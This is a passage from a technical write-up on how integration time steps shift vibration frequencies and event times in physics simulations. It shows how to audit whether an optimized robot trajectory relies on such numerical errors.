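The best measurements of the frequency shift come from chemistry. Chemists simulate a molecule with the Verlet method and use its motion to calculate which frequencies of infrared light it would absorb. Each vibration appears as a peak in this spectrum. Hydrogen atoms vibrate so fast that a time step of one femtosecond (a millionth of a nanosecond) covers roughly a tenth of a cycle. Their peaks therefore appear at frequencies that are too high, an error chemists call a blue shift.

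Tikhonov (2024), in *PyRAMD Scheme*, measured the timing error in methane. He ran ten simulations at each of four time steps, using the same force model throughout and starting states drawn at 300 K. With a step of 0.1 femtoseconds, the peak for carbon–hydrogen bond stretching was at about 3,015 cm⁻¹, a unit proportional to frequency. With a step of 1.5 femtoseconds, it was at about 3,150 cm⁻¹, or 4.5% higher.

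The spring formula predicts a shift to about 3,115 cm⁻¹. Each run lasted only half a picosecond, which limits the resolution to about 67 cm⁻¹, so the difference isn't evidence against the formula. As with the driven spring, a chemist who read the best driving frequency off the coarse spectrum would aim too high, in this case by 135 cm⁻¹.

In *An efficient time-stepping scheme for ab initio molecular dynamics simulations*, Tsuchida (2015) used much longer runs, simulating 125 flexible water molecules for 1.2 nanoseconds at each of seven time steps from 0.3 to 2.1 femtoseconds. Every run began from the same state. The high-frequency part of the spectrum shifted substantially at large steps, while the part below 1,000 cm⁻¹ stayed the same. Both results agree with the formula, which at the largest step gives a shift of roughly 9 to 12% for the oxygen–hydrogen stretch but less than 0.7% at 1,000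 cm⁻¹. Energy drift was negligible in every run.

Tsuchida then used the spring formula in reverse to recover the true frequency from each measured one, and the spectra from different time steps agreed very well. Tikhonov's methane peaks also returned to their correct positions. Tikhonov had already tested an equivalent correction on hydrogen fluoride and formic acid in *Simple posterior frequency correction for vibrational spectra from molecular dynamics* (2016). Real molecular bonds aren't perfect springs, and the water molecules also collide and pull on each other, so these results suggest that the formula also works outside the ideal case.

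Other groups report the same pattern. Kaprálová, Bouř and Horníček (2007) found that frequencies were accurate enough with steps below about 0.5 femtoseconds, and that lower frequencies were more accurate than higher ones. *Dimension-free path-integral molecular dynamics without preconditioning* (2019) used a different integration scheme for water, with steps from 0.2 to 1.4 femtoseconds. The only significant effect of the time step on its spectrum was a slight blue shift of the oxygen–hydrogen stretch at the largest step. *The CP-PAW code package for first-principles calculations from a user's perspective* (2026) gives a quick estimate of less than 2% for Verlet's frequency error with about ten steps per cycle, and the formula gives 1.7%.

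None of these studies used an optimizer, so they confirm the frequency error but don't show that anything exploited it. Tsuchida's study does show that better energy accuracy does little to correct the frequency error. He also tested a version of Verlet that transforms the state once before the run and transforms it back whenever the user needs output. This version allowed time steps twice as long for the same energy accuracy, but the blue shift remained. For a spring, its numerical frequency is exactly the same as standard Verlet's.

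## Testing tasks decided by release, catch or impact times

In a simulation of a driven spring, timing error can accumulate over many cycles. A throw, catch or collision depends on a single moment, so a timing error of a few milliseconds can decide the score even when the motion before it was short.

### Where a wrong event time comes from

An event can happen at the wrong time because of drift, rounding or the contact model.

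Drift is the lead or lag that the integrator builds up while the parts move freely. For example, a 5 Hz vibration simulated with a 10 ms time step is off by 41 ms after 10 seconds.

A fixed-step simulator rounds event times because it acts only at multiples of the step size h. It opens a gripper at the first step after the planned time and detects a collision only once two bodies overlap. Either event can be up to one step late, and is half a step late on average.

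The contact model affects timing because many simulators replace a rigid bounce, which takes no time, with a stiff spring that pushes overlapping bodies apart. A ball stays in contact with the spring for half a vibration, which is 20 ms if the contact vibrates at 25 Hz.

Halving the time step separates these causes fairly well. It cuts an oscillator's drift to a quarter and halves the largest possible rounding delay, but the spring still holds the ball for about 20 ms, because that contact time is part of the model rather than an integration error.

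An engineer can also test for rounding without changing the time step, by gradually moving the ball's starting point through the distance it covers in one step. For a ball moving at 2 m/s with a 2 ms step, this is 4 mm. Drift and contact time barely change over this distance, but the rounding delay varies from zero to one full step. A score that jumps during this sweep depends on where the impact falls within a step.

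### The flight time of a thrown ball

A ball under constant gravity has no frequency, so the oscillator formula says nothing about it. Its timing error is even simpler to derive.

Suppose the ball leaves the hand upwards at speed u and lands at the same height. Its true flight time is 2u/g. Velocity-first Euler, the semi-implicit rule from the first section, moves the ball with the speeds u − gh, u − 2gh and so on. After n steps, at time t = nh, adding up these movements gives a height of

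ut − ½gt² − ½ght

The last term is the error. The height returns to zero at t = 2u/g − h, so the simulated flight is exactly one step too short. Position-first Euler moves the ball with the old speeds u, u − gh and so on, which changes the sign of the last term and makes the flight exactly one step too long. Verlet uses the average of the old and new speeds, which is exact when the acceleration is constant, so its flight time is right for any time step.

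The error in flight time is the same for a high throw and a low one. It is proportional to the time step h, so halving the step only halves the error. With MuJoCo's default integrator and time step, every flight is 2 ms too short.

If the ball lands at a different height from where it was released, the simulated flight is too short by about (h/2)(1 + u/w), where h is the time step, u is the vertical speed at release and w is the vertical speed at landing. A ball dropped from rest lands half a step early. A ball thrown up to a shelf lands more than one step early, because its vertical speed is lower at landing than at release.

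These results describe the smooth curve through the computed positions, but the simulator detects the landing at the end of a step. *FlipItRight* (Dawne and Park, 2026), for example, describes a planner for throwing objects so that they land in a chosen orientation. The planner advances the predicted flight in steps and stops once the object's lowest corner has reached the target height, which rounds the landing time up. An object spinning at 10 radians per second turns by 1.1° in 2 ms, more than the planner's half-degree tolerance for the predicted landing angle.

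### Repeated throws and bounces

Whether the one-step error adds up depends on what starts the next flight.

In a velocity-first simulation, each ball a juggler throws lands one time step early. If the juggler throws at fixed clock times, this error never grows. If each throw begins when the previous ball lands, the errors add up, and after 100 throws at a 2 ms step the simulation is 200 ms ahead. *Rapid On-Robot Learning for Dynamic Manipulation Skills* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a juggling robot that follows a fixed clock. When one movement runs late, the schedule doesn't shift, and later movements have to make up the lost time.

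Timing error is worse for a bouncing ball because the ball carries its speed into the next flight. Velocity-first Euler returns the ball to the floor at a speed of u − gh instead of u. If the program reverses this velocity at the end of the step, the next flight starts too slowly and is three steps short, and the one after that is five steps short. After N flights, the ball is N²h ahead in time.

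For an ideal ball that loses no energy, with half-second flights and a 2 ms time step, the calculation gives these results.

| Rule | Ten separate throws, one after another | Ten flights of a bouncing ball | Height of the tenth flight compared with the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity-first Euler | 20 ms early | 200 ms early | 14% lower |
| Position-first Euler | 20 ms late | 200 ms late | 15% higher |
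| Verlet | exact | exact | unchanged |

Unlike the pure timing errors of a spring, the bouncing ball's errors would show up in an energy log. They also depend on when the program reverses the velocity. If the velocity-first program reverses it between its two updates instead of after them, the ball gains speed at each bounce and ends about 160 ms late.

The table leaves out rounding. Suppose the simulator detects an impact slightly after it happened. The ball is then below the floor and needs about as long again to climb back out, so the bounce is delayed by about twice the detection lag. This delay averages one step per bounce if the impacts fall evenly across the steps, and is at most two steps. Even Verlet, which computes the flights exactly, would typically finish the nine bounces about 18 ms late.

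### Two motions that have to meet

When two moving parts must meet, only the difference between their leads matters. With a 10 ms step, two arms that both swing at 5 Hz would each be 41 ms early after 10 seconds. They would still meet, but earlier than planned.

Suppose a gripper oscillating at 5 Hz has to meet a part swinging at 2 Hz, and both are due to pass through the centre after 10 seconds. The oscillator formula gives the lead of each.

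| Time step | 5 Hz lead | 2 Hz lead | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 41 ms | 6.6 ms | about 35 ms |
| 2 ms | 1.6 ms | 0.3 ms | about 1.4 ms |

At the larger step, the gripper is already 88% of the way from the centre to the end of its swing when the part reaches the centre. If it swings 5 cm to either side, it misses the part by 4.4 cm. At the smaller step, it misses by about 2 mm, and the timing error is shorter than a single time step.

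An optimizer that can choose the starting phases would adjust them to cancel the timing mismatch in the simulator. Its plan would succeed there but miss by 35 ms in the true system. Starting the gripper 35 ms earlier or later, depending on the direction of the miss, would fix the plan, so the task can also succeed in the true system, but with different starting phases.

Leads from different causes combine in the same way. If the gripper has to catch a thrown ball instead, velocity-first Euler makes the ball 10 ms early and the gripper 41 ms early, a mismatch of about 31 ms. Replacing the integrator only for the ball's flight would make the catch worse, because the ball's lead partly cancels the gripper's.

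### Impacts within the same time step

If two impacts happen less than one step apart, the simulator may treat them as simultaneous. This can change the outcome completely.

Three balls are in a row on a frictionless track. The middle ball, B, is at rest and weighs three times as much as each of the others. Ball A arrives from the left and ball C from the right, both at 1 m/s, and no energy is lost in the collisions. The usual formulas for momentum and energy give three different results, depending on whether A hits B first, C hits B first, or both hit at the same time.

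| Impacts | A afterwards | B afterwards | C afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hits first | 0.5 m/s left | 0.25 m/s left | 1.25 m/s right |
| C hits first | 1.25 m/s left | 0.25 m/s right | 0.5 m/s right |
| Both in one calculation | 1 m/s left | at rest | 1 m/s right |

All three outcomes conserve momentum and energy exactly, so checking those quantities cannot reveal a wrong order. The last row comes from a solver that requires each pair of balls to separate as fast as it approached, and applies this condition to both pairs at once. A solver that handles contacts one at a time would give the first or second row, depending on which contact it lists first.

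Suppose the task is to leave B where it is. In the true system, any difference in arrival times sends B off at 0.25 m/s. The simulator with the joint calculation leaves B at rest whenever both arrivals fall within the same step. Arrivals 1 ms apart do so in 90% of cases at h = 10 ms and in half of cases at h = 2 ms. An optimizer could easily find a plan that leaves B at rest only in the simulator, and that plan would exploit event rounding.

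A smaller time step narrows this window but doesn't close it. If the simulator uses contact springs that keep the balls in contact for 20 ms, two impacts 5 ms apart overlap however small the step is, and the result then depends on the springs.

The simulator can also miss an impact entirely. In *Exact Collision Gradients for Ellipsoids in Differentiable Simulation*, Dutta and Dey (2026) tested a small disc striking a thin ellipse. With a fixed 10 ms step, the simulation missed 26 of 50 near-grazing impacts at 80° from head-on and 38 of 50 at 85°, because the disc entered and left the tip of the ellipse between two checks. If a task penalizes collisions, an optimizer might learn to pass through an obstacle in this way.

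### Policies trained with coarse event times

The clearest experiment on learning from rounded event times doesn't involve mechanics. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Event-Driven Multi-Agent Decision Processes*, Menda, Chen and colleagues (2017) trained three simulated aircraft to put out nine fires. They compared fixed-step simulators with an event-driven one, which jumps from each event to the next and so keeps their exact order.

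Each fire needed 3 seconds of attention, but an aircraft that chose to fight one stayed for a random time averaging 3 seconds, so about half of single attempts failed. With a time step above 1 second, the simulator rounded the stay up to more than 3 seconds, and every attempt succeeded. The aircraft received a penalty if two of them fought the same fire, so it mattered whether one could put it out alone.

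Menda and colleagues trained five policies in each simulator, with time steps from 0.1 to 10 seconds, and tested them all in the event-driven simulator. Policies trained with steps below 1 second did as well as those trained on exact event times, but longer steps led to substantially worse performance.

To check the explanation, they reduced the required time from 3 to 2.9999 seconds. At a step of exactly 1 second, the simulator had still treated a fire as alive after a 3-second stay. The reduction hardly changes the real task but makes every attempt succeed at that step size. As they predicted, the policies trained this way also did worse in the event-driven test.

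This is close to an exploit in the sense used here, because the policies learned to rely on a success that only rounding made possible. The experiment doesn't show a reversed ranking, because Menda and colleagues don't report how the policies trained on exact times would have scored in the coarse simulator. They also say that they tailored the task to demonstrate the problem, so the result doesn't show how often rounding matters in ordinary tasks.

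For their second result, on larger groups, they drew one event time per agent from each of several distributions and looked for the step size that kept the chance of two events sharing a step below 10%. Between 2 and 20 agents, this step size fell roughly as the number of agents to the power −2.2. One would expect this because each pair of agents is another chance of a coincidence, and the number of pairs grows from 1 with two agents to 190 with twenty. A robot hand with many fingertips has the same difficulty if its contacts are spread randomly over time.

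### Correcting the time of impact

Rounding also misleads gradient-based optimizers, and correcting this has become a research topic. *DiffTaichi* (Hu, Anderson et al., 2019) illustrates the basic problem using a ball that moves towards a frictionless floor at constant speed v, without gravity, and bounces back at the same speed.

If the ball starts at height y, it reaches the floor at time y/v. At the end of a run of length T, its height is vT − y. Raising the start by a millimetre lowers the end by a millimetre, so the true gradient is −1.

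A simulator that notices the bounce at step k instead ends with the ball at

y + vT − 2vkh

While k stays the same, raising the start by a millimetre *raises* the end by a millimetre, so the gradient is +1 however small the time step is. Each time the start rises by vh, k increases by one and the final height drops by 2vh. A graph of final height against starting height is therefore a sawtooth that falls overall, although each tooth slopes upwards.

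An optimizer that follows the gradient moves in the wrong direction, but one that samples many starting heights detects the overall downward trend. Rounding can improve the sampling optimizer's result by at most the height of one tooth, which is 8 mm at 2 m/s with a 2 ms step.

Time-of-impact correction fixes this by splitting the step in which the bodies meet. The program divides the remaining gap by the closing speed to estimate when they touch, moves the ball at its old velocity until then, and uses the new velocity for the rest of the step. Hu and colleagues found that this greatly improved the optimization of controllers for simulated robots, although it hardly changed the simulated motion. A controller optimized with the correction also worked well in a simulator without it, so at least in that case, the rounding had harmed the optimization much more than the performance of the finished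 controller.

Later work supported the correction for simple bounces. *Differentiable Physics Simulations with Contacts* (2022) compared several simulators on a test with one elastic bounce and found accurate gradients only in the three that used the time of impact. However, *Improving Gradient Computation for Differentiable Physics Simulation with Contacts* (2023) argued that correcting the position after the bounce isn't enough when the direction of the contact can change during optimization.

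Schwarke, Klemm and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion via Differentiable Simulation*, tested the correction on a four-legged robot with twelve joints. The correction reduced how far the feet sank into the ground but barely improved learning. They suggest the estimate was too crude, since it assumes the gap closes at a constant rate. Their learning method also used gradients only over short stretches, which smooths out some of the errors.

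In the same experiments, policies exploited the contact model. With soft, springy ground, they earned the highest reward of all by bouncing as if on a trampoline. When Schwarke and colleagues ran one of these policies on hard ground, the robot lost its balance and fell within a few time steps. The springiness was part of the model, so more accurate integration wouldn't have removed the incentive to bounce.

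Dutta and Dey show how much a crude impact time can worsen results when the surfaces are curved. In their pinball task, a thin flipper strikes a ball moving at 4 m/s, and the optimizer chooses when the flipper starts and how fast it turns. The ball should reach a target one second after the start. They compared three ways of finding the impact time on 20 targets with a 10 ms step.

| Impact time | Median miss | Runs within 1 mm |
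|---|---|---|
| Linear estimate, ignoring the flipper's rotation | 7.2 cm | 0 of 20 |
| Linear estimate, including the rotation | 1.2 mm | 10 of 20 |
| Exact | far below 1 mm | 20 of 20 |

Every run started about 20 cm off target, and the simplest estimate made five of them worse. For bodies that don't rotate, Dutta and Dey derive the relative error in the gradient of the impact time as

v·s·sin β·tan β / (r₁ + r₂)

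Here v is the relative speed, s the delay before the simulator detects the impact, β the angle from head-on, and r₁ and r₂ the radii of curvature where the bodies touch. For the ball and flipper, with a delay of 5 ms and an angle of 45°, the formula gives 0.2% on the flat side of the flipper and 17% at its tip. It gives zero for a head-on impact, so simple bounce tests make the linear estimate look better than it is.

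These misses are failures to find a good plan rather than exploits, because Dutta and Dey don't show that the simulator rated the bad plans above the good ones. The runs that included rotation may be closer to examples of a misplaced optimum, since they stopped where the simulator's gradient vanished, usually a short distance from the true best control.

### Adaptive steps for springy contacts

Time-of-impact correction assumes that the velocity changes instantaneously. In MuJoCo, a contact force acts over several steps and changes as the bodies press together, so there is no single moment at which to split the step.

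Paulus, Geist and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control*, using MuJoCo XLA, a version of MuJoCo that can calculate gradients. They simulated throwing simple shapes onto a surface at the default time step of 2 ms and changed the initial velocity slightly between runs. With stiff contacts, the score oscillated rapidly as the velocity changed, and the gradients fluctuated strongly.

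In a simpler test with a point mass, reducing the step from 0.1 to 0.0001 greatly reduced the errors for a springy contact, but the gradient for an instantaneous bounce still had the wrong sign. An engineer who halves the step to check a gradient should therefore know which kind of contact the simulator uses.

Taking very small steps throughout a run uses a lot of computing time, so Paulus and colleagues added adaptive integration. At each step, their program calculates the next state with two methods of different accuracy. If the results differ too much, it rejects the step and tries a smaller one. This concentrates the computation on the short periods of contact. In a test with a bouncing cube, adaptive integration reduced the errors in both the score and the gradient by several orders of magnitude for the same computing time.

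They also used the simulator to infer the width of a real 10 cm acrylic cube from recordings of it being tossed onto a table. Fixed steps could recover the width to within about 5%, and adaptive steps improved the estimate significantly. This suggests that errors during contact can distort a model fitted to real data. If an engineer measures a machine by fitting a coarse simulator to it, the measured parameters may include the timing error.

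### From timing error to landing error

How far a late release shifts the landing point depends mostly on what the hand is doing at that moment.

Suppose the hand moves in a straight line at constant velocity and the ball lands at the height of the planned release. A release that is late by δ moves the starting point forward by vₓδ, where vₓ is the horizontal speed. It also raises the starting point, which lengthens the flight by δ and carries the ball another vₓδ, so the landing point moves by about 2vₓδ. If the hand is speeding up, the ball also leaves too fast and lands farther still, because a throw's range grows with the square of its speed.

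For a throw at 3 m/s and 45°, which should travel 92 cm, the landing errors are as follows.

| Error | h = 2 ms | h = 10 ms |
|---|---|---|
| Flight one step too short | 0.4 cm short | 2.1 cm short |
| Release one step late, steady hand | 0.8 cm long | 4.2 cm long |
| Release one step late, hand speeding up at 20 m/s² | 3.3 cm long | 17 cm long |

Keeping the hand's velocity steady therefore makes the throw about four times less sensitive to release time. Dawne and Park's planner keeps it nearly constant during the last part of the swing. Their robot succeeded in 90% of 120 throws with objects of different shapes, sizes and weights. Maximizing simulated distance alone does not favor such a swing, since a simulated gripper can release at the perfect instant every time.

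On real robots, the gripper usually causes a much larger timing error than the integrator. *Data efficient Robotic Object Throwing with Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a calibration with a rubber ball thrown at 1.2, 2.0 and 2.8 m/s. The experimenters sent the opening command between 0 and 0.30 seconds before the planned release, compared the landing distances with the ballistic prediction, and chose a lead of 0.24 seconds. A hand moving at a constant 2.8 m/s would travel about 67 cm in that time.

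A delay is easy to compensate for only when it is constant. *Fast Planning for Multi-object Multi-target Throwing* (2026) reports that some throws missed even though their timing included a release delay measured with a force sensor. The paper attributes the misses mainly to the assumption that the object leaves the hand instantly, without sliding or pivoting, and says that variation in the release time added to the problem.

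The juggling robot of Lee and colleagues shows how such errors can be corrected together. Its fingers take about 80 ms to open and close, and its camera system reports a ball's position about 100 ms late. The initial model was too inaccurate to sustain even one juggling cycle. After each throw, the robot compared the landing point with the intended one and adjusted later throws. It learned the basic three-ball pattern in an average of 53 seconds of physical practice. The same adjustments would also compensate for a model in which every flight was one time step too short.

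Catching leaves more room for feedback. The juggling robot keeps updating its planned catch until 0.1 seconds before the ball arrives. *Spatiotemporal Agility* (2026) describes a four-legged robot that learns to intercept thrown balls. When the landing point was less than a metre away, the robot mostly arrived before the ball and had time to steady itself. A policy that arrives early and waits can tolerate a timing error of several milliseconds, which would be too large for a policy that sweeps a hand through the ball's path at the last instant.

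None of these throwing and catching studies reports varying the simulator's time step to see whether the result changed. Their delays of tens or hundreds of milliseconds suggest that an integration error of 2 ms would rarely decide success on hardware. But the calculated errors are large enough to matter at a 10 ms step when the hand is accelerating or a flexible arm has been vibrating for several seconds.

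## Auditing an optimized trajectory for dependence on timing error

An engineer can find out whether a high-scoring plan depends on timing error by replaying it with smaller time steps. The full audit has seven steps, but the first three need only three simulation runs. If the plan's score barely changes across those runs, the plan doesn't depend on the timing error at its original time step.

### Step 1: Fix the controls in physical time

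Optimizers often store a plan as a list with one command per time step. Replaying that list with half the time step would run the commands twice as fast, which is a different plan. Each command therefore needs a start time in seconds, and the control period (how long the controller holds each command) must stay the same. A command that lasts 10 ms covers one step at h = 10 ms, two at 5 ms and four at 2.5 ms.

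The same goes for everything else the program counts in steps, such as sensor delays, filters, episode length and the discount factor. Halving the step would double the total reward if the program added a reward at every step, so it should add rewards only at control times.

Off-by-one-step errors are easy to make. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) found that the published evaluation code for a simulator of a four-legged robot supplied every joint command one step late. One step was 20 ms, about twelve times the lead that a 5 Hz vibration builds up in 10 seconds at a 2 ms time step.

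Before changing the time step, the engineer should replay the plan at the original step and check that the result is identical. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes SimuGuard, a tool that does this for robot benchmarks. It starts every replay from the beginning of the episode, because restoring a saved PhysX state in which bodies were already touching made the motion diverge by millimetres to centimetres. It also restores values outside the physics, such as the commanded gripper opening that one benchmark uses to decide success.

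### Step 2: Replay at h, h/2 and h/4

Let t(h) be the time of some event, such as a vibrating part passing through its centre, in the run with time step h. With a second-order method, halving the step removes three quarters of the timing error. The gap between the first two runs is therefore three quarters of the whole error, and

lead at h ≈ (4/3) × [t(h/2) − t(h)]

A negative result means the simulation lags. The gap between the runs at h/2 and h/4 should be a quarter of the gap between the runs at h and h/2. If it isn't, the formula doesn't apply.

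| Second gap compared with the first | Likely reading |
|---|---|
| About a quarter | Second-order error, so use the formula |
| About half | First-order error, for example from damping or flight time; the error at h is twice the first gap |
| Both gaps near zero | The integrator has little effect on this event |
| No pattern | Event rounding, a setting still tied to the step, or chaos |

The formula remains accurate even with fairly coarse steps. For a spring simulated with Verlet at hω = 1, the first gap is 4.3 times the second, and the estimated lead is 2% too large.

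The engineer should interpolate event times between steps, because rounding to the nearest step can hide a small timing difference between the runs. They should also match events by count, comparing the fiftieth passage in one run with the fiftieth in the other, because once one run leads by more than half a cycle, the event nearest in time is the wrong one.

Checking how an error shrinks with the time step can also rule out the integrator as its cause. *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants* (Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael, 2026) gives an example from Acrobot, a simulated two-link pendulum with a motor at its middle joint. One version leaves a term out of the equations of motion. Its energy drift looked like an integration error but levelled off near 0.017% however small the time step was.

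### Step 3: Compare event times, energy and score

The engineer can't tell from the score alone why two runs differ. A pass-or-fail score can also stay the same while the plan comes close to failing, so the engineer should record the margin, such as the distance from a target.

| Event times | Energy | Score | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | Same | Same | Harmless timing error |
| Shift | Same | Changes | The score depends on timing |
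| Same | Changes | Changes | The score depends on an energy error |
| Shift | Changes | Changes | Mixed; a motor may have done different work because of its timing |
| Same | Same | Changes | Event detection or the scoring code |

Energies are best compared at matching events rather than matching clock times, because two runs that are out of phase are at different points of their energy wobble at any given clock time. If motors act on the system, subtracting their work from the change in energy leaves the change due to friction and the integrator.

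To find when the error arises, the engineer can use the small time step for only part of the run. Zhou and colleagues similarly change a solver setting 0.1 seconds before a suspicious contact and confirm that everything before it is identical. If refining only the last 0.1 seconds restores the accurate result, the cause is probably event rounding or contact. If the error is instead drift accumulated over a steady vibration, refining the second half of the run removes only about half of the lead.

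### Step 4: Replay with an error of the opposite sign

Verlet makes a spring oscillate too fast, and the implicit midpoint rule makes it oscillate too slowly by twice as much. The true event time can therefore be estimated as the point a third of the way from the Verlet time to the midpoint time. For a 5 Hz vibration after 10 seconds at a 10 ms step, the Verlet run is about 41 ms early and the midpoint run about 81 ms late, but the estimate is off by less than half a millisecond. If the simulator has no midpoint option, a small separate model of the vibrating part is enough for the comparison.

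A plan that passes under both Verlet and the midpoint rule probably doesn't depend on the simulated motion running early or late. Failure under the midpoint rule is weaker evidence that a plan does depend on timing error, because the midpoint rule's error is larger than Verlet's and could make a sound plan fail.

Swapping the two orderings of semi-implicit Euler is not a substitute, because both give a spring exactly the same wrong frequency. The swap is still useful for throws, where it reverses the error in the ball's flight time.

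For a pendulum, even Verlet and midpoint can err in the same direction. Verlet's timing error changes sign at a release angle of about 157°, and the same calculation gives about 117° for the midpoint rule. Between these angles both run fast, so the true time is not between their results. Replaying the trajectory with each rule at half the step size shows whether that rule runs fast or slow.

### Step 5: Run the policy as well as its recorded controls

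If the plan came from a feedback policy, replaying the recorded commands at the smaller step shows whether they work only with the simulator's original timing. The policy can also be run at that step to see whether it corrects for the difference.

| Recorded controls at the small step | Policy at the small step | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | No dependence on the original time step |
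| Fail | Pass | Feedback corrects the error |
| Fail | Fail | The policy may depend on the error |
| Pass | Fail | The policy reacts badly to small differences; repeat from several starts |

Singh's audit shows that a feedback policy can keep a simulated robot upright even when the model predicts recorded motion poorly. He built a MuJoCo model of the robot and played the recorded joint commands into it. After 100 control steps, or 2 seconds, the model's prediction of the recorded motion was less accurate than the assumption that nothing had changed since the start. Yet when the original developers' feedback policy controlled the same model, the simulated robot fell in only 1 of 80 episodes.

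The two tests can also differ in the other direction. Zhou and colleagues studied a fault in which PhysX detected a false overlap between an object and its container and threw the object out. In one task, a policy succeeded in 87.5% of episodes. Replaying the affected episodes with a speed limit on the ejected object left this figure unchanged, but new runs of the policy with the limit on throughout succeeded only 50% of the time. The limit may have interfered with something else the task needed, so an engineer who changes a simulator setting needs to check for such side effects before attributing a drop in success to the policy.

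### Step 6: Optimize again at the smaller step

To tell a misplaced optimum from an impossible success, the engineer reruns the optimizer at the smaller step with the same control limits, starting some runs from the old plan and others from scratch. If a new plan succeeds, the optimum was only misplaced. If repeated searches fail, the original success may have been impossible in the true system, but the optimizer may also have missed a solution. A bound derived from the equations can settle whether success was possible, as it did for the beam whose tip could never travel more than 1.82 cm.

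The engineer also uses the new plan to identify an exploit, scoring both plans at both time steps and checking whether their ranking reverses.

### Step 7: Search for the largest gap

The first six steps test the plans that an optimizer happened to return. The last one tests the simulator over the whole range of plans, by giving the optimizer a different goal, to maximize

score at h − score at h/4

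A second search maximizes the opposite difference to find good plans that the coarse simulation scores too low. Both searches should reject candidates whose contacts or energy balance differ between the two runs, to keep the focus on timing.

Suppose plan A scores best in the coarse simulator and plan B scores best in the accurate one. A scores at least as well as B in the coarse simulator, so A's accurate score can be lower than B's by at most the largest overrating plus the largest underrating. A search may miss the largest gaps, however, so finding only small ones is evidence of safety but not proof.

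Testing random trajectories is a poor substitute for auditing the optimized one. In the beam example, the simulated tip is past the switch for only about 1% of the first 30 seconds. A check of a hundred randomly chosen moments would miss every false success more than a third of the time, while an optimizer would search directly for one.

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) applies the same idea to training a simulator. It treats training as a game in which one player looks for the policy whose simulated and real values differ most, and the other adjusts the simulator to shrink that difference. The paper argues that training for average accuracy misses the errors that matter, because an optimizer looks for the worst ones. *Rigid Body Adversarial Attacks* (2025) searches over objects instead of policies. It presents a method for designing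 blocks that behave just like ordinary ones in a rigid-body simulation but as differently as possible in a simulation that lets them deform. In one example, a collision topples a stack of the altered blocks.

### An invented case

This example is invented, but its numbers come from the spring formulas. A pen on the tip of a flexible rod swings 3 cm to either side at 4 Hz, without damping. The plan lowers the pen onto paper at a preset time between 12.00 and 12.10 seconds, in multiples of 10 ms, and succeeds if the mark is within 0.5 cm of the centre line. Using Verlet with a 10 ms step, the optimizer chooses 12.03 seconds.

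| Replay of the plan | Tip passes the centre | Distance of mark from the line |
|---|---|---|
| Verlet, 10 ms | 12.031 s | 0.05 cm |
| Verlet, 5 ms | 12.055 s | 1.7 cm |
| Verlet, 2.5 ms | 12.061 s | 2.1 cm |
| Implicit midpoint, 10 ms | 12.126 s | 2.0 cm |

The gap between successive Verlet runs shrinks fourfold, from 23.9 to 6.0 ms. If the gaps keep shrinking at that rate, they add up to four thirds of the first, or 31.9 ms, which puts the true passage at 12.0625 seconds. Going a third of the way from the Verlet time to the midpoint method's time gives 12.062 seconds, in good agreement. The energy stays within 1.6% of its starting value, even at the largest step.

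A feedback version of the controller measures the tip's position and speed and uses them to time the drop. It succeeds at every time-step size, but the drop time recorded in its 10 ms run fails when replayed at 2.5 ms, as the plan does.

Optimizing again at 2.5 ms gives a drop time of 12.06 seconds.

| Drop time | Distance at h = 10 ms | Distance at h = 2.5 ms |
|---|---|---|
| 12.03 s | 0.05 cm, pass | 2.1 cm, fail |
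| 12.06 s | 2.0 cm, fail | 0.04 cm, pass |

The ranking reverses, so the original plan is an exploit, and its optimum is off by about 30 ms. When all earlier drop times are included, the mark's position differs by up to 2.2 cm between the two time steps, with the largest difference near the end of the run. The difference stays below 0.5 cm during the first 2.6 seconds, so the 10 ms step would be accurate enough for a much earlier drop, with some margin.

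Dropping the pen 30 ms later makes the plan work for these equations. On a physical rod, a 1% error in stiffness would shift the time of the passage by about 60 ms, so a preset drop time would be unreliable even with perfect integration.

### False alarms from chaos

In chaotic motion, the replays can disagree completely even if the plan exploited nothing. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael met this problem when they compared software releases of the same simulated environments, giving both releases in each pair identical starting states and actions. For a double pendulum balanced on a cart, thirteen pairs ended far apart, which looked like the largest change in the audit. After the first step, however, they had differed by no more than 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is rounding error. In the pair with the faster growth, the difference then increased tenfold about every 32 steps. They therefore recommend judging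 such comparisons by the first step. A step-halving replay of the same system would separate much sooner, because integration errors are far larger than rounding errors.

The engineer can test for chaos by repeating the original run with the starting position changed by one part in a million. If this shifts the event about as much as halving the time step does, the gap between replays at different time steps is weak evidence about the integrator. A more informative test is to run the plan from a hundred slightly different starting states at each time step and compare success rates. If the plan succeeds 90% of the time at h but only 40% at h/4, the time step affects the outcome. If it succeeds 5% of the time at both, the plan is fragile, and the optimizer probably picked a lucky run rather than exploiting the integrator.

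### What conservation checks miss

When the implicit midpoint rule simulates a spring, it conserves energy exactly, but the simulated motion lags behind the true motion. Checking other conserved quantities wouldn't reveal the lag, because each depends only on the state of the system and not on when the system reaches it.

Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael tested a more systematic check based on polynomial invariants, which are formulas in the observed variables that must stay zero or constant. Examples are cos²θ + sin²θ − 1, which is zero for any joint angle θ, and Acrobot's energy when its motor is off. They planted fifteen faults in their own versions of Acrobot and Reacher, a simulated two-joint arm. With noise-free data, the check detected all fifteen and identified the violated relation each time.

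Two of the faults were numerical. One used explicit Euler instead of a fourth-order method, and the other used a much larger time step. Both showed up as energy drift. But changing the integrator or time step doesn't change the exact formulas, so only the size of the violation can reveal the fault, and a pure phase error on a spring causes no lasting violation.

The integrator's energy drift also limits how small an effect the check can detect. Gymnasium, a widely used collection of test environments, simulates Acrobot using the fourth-order Runge–Kutta method with a time step of 0.2 seconds.

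| Time step | Relative energy drift | Smallest mass error traced to the energy formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s, as supplied | 0.36% | None, even at 30% |
| 0.05 s | 0.0004% | 0.1% or less |
| 0.01 s | 0.0000015% | 0.1% or less |

At the supplied time step, energy drift hides the effect of a second link that is 30% too heavy. A normal-looking energy record from such a simulator is therefore weak evidence that even the masses are right.

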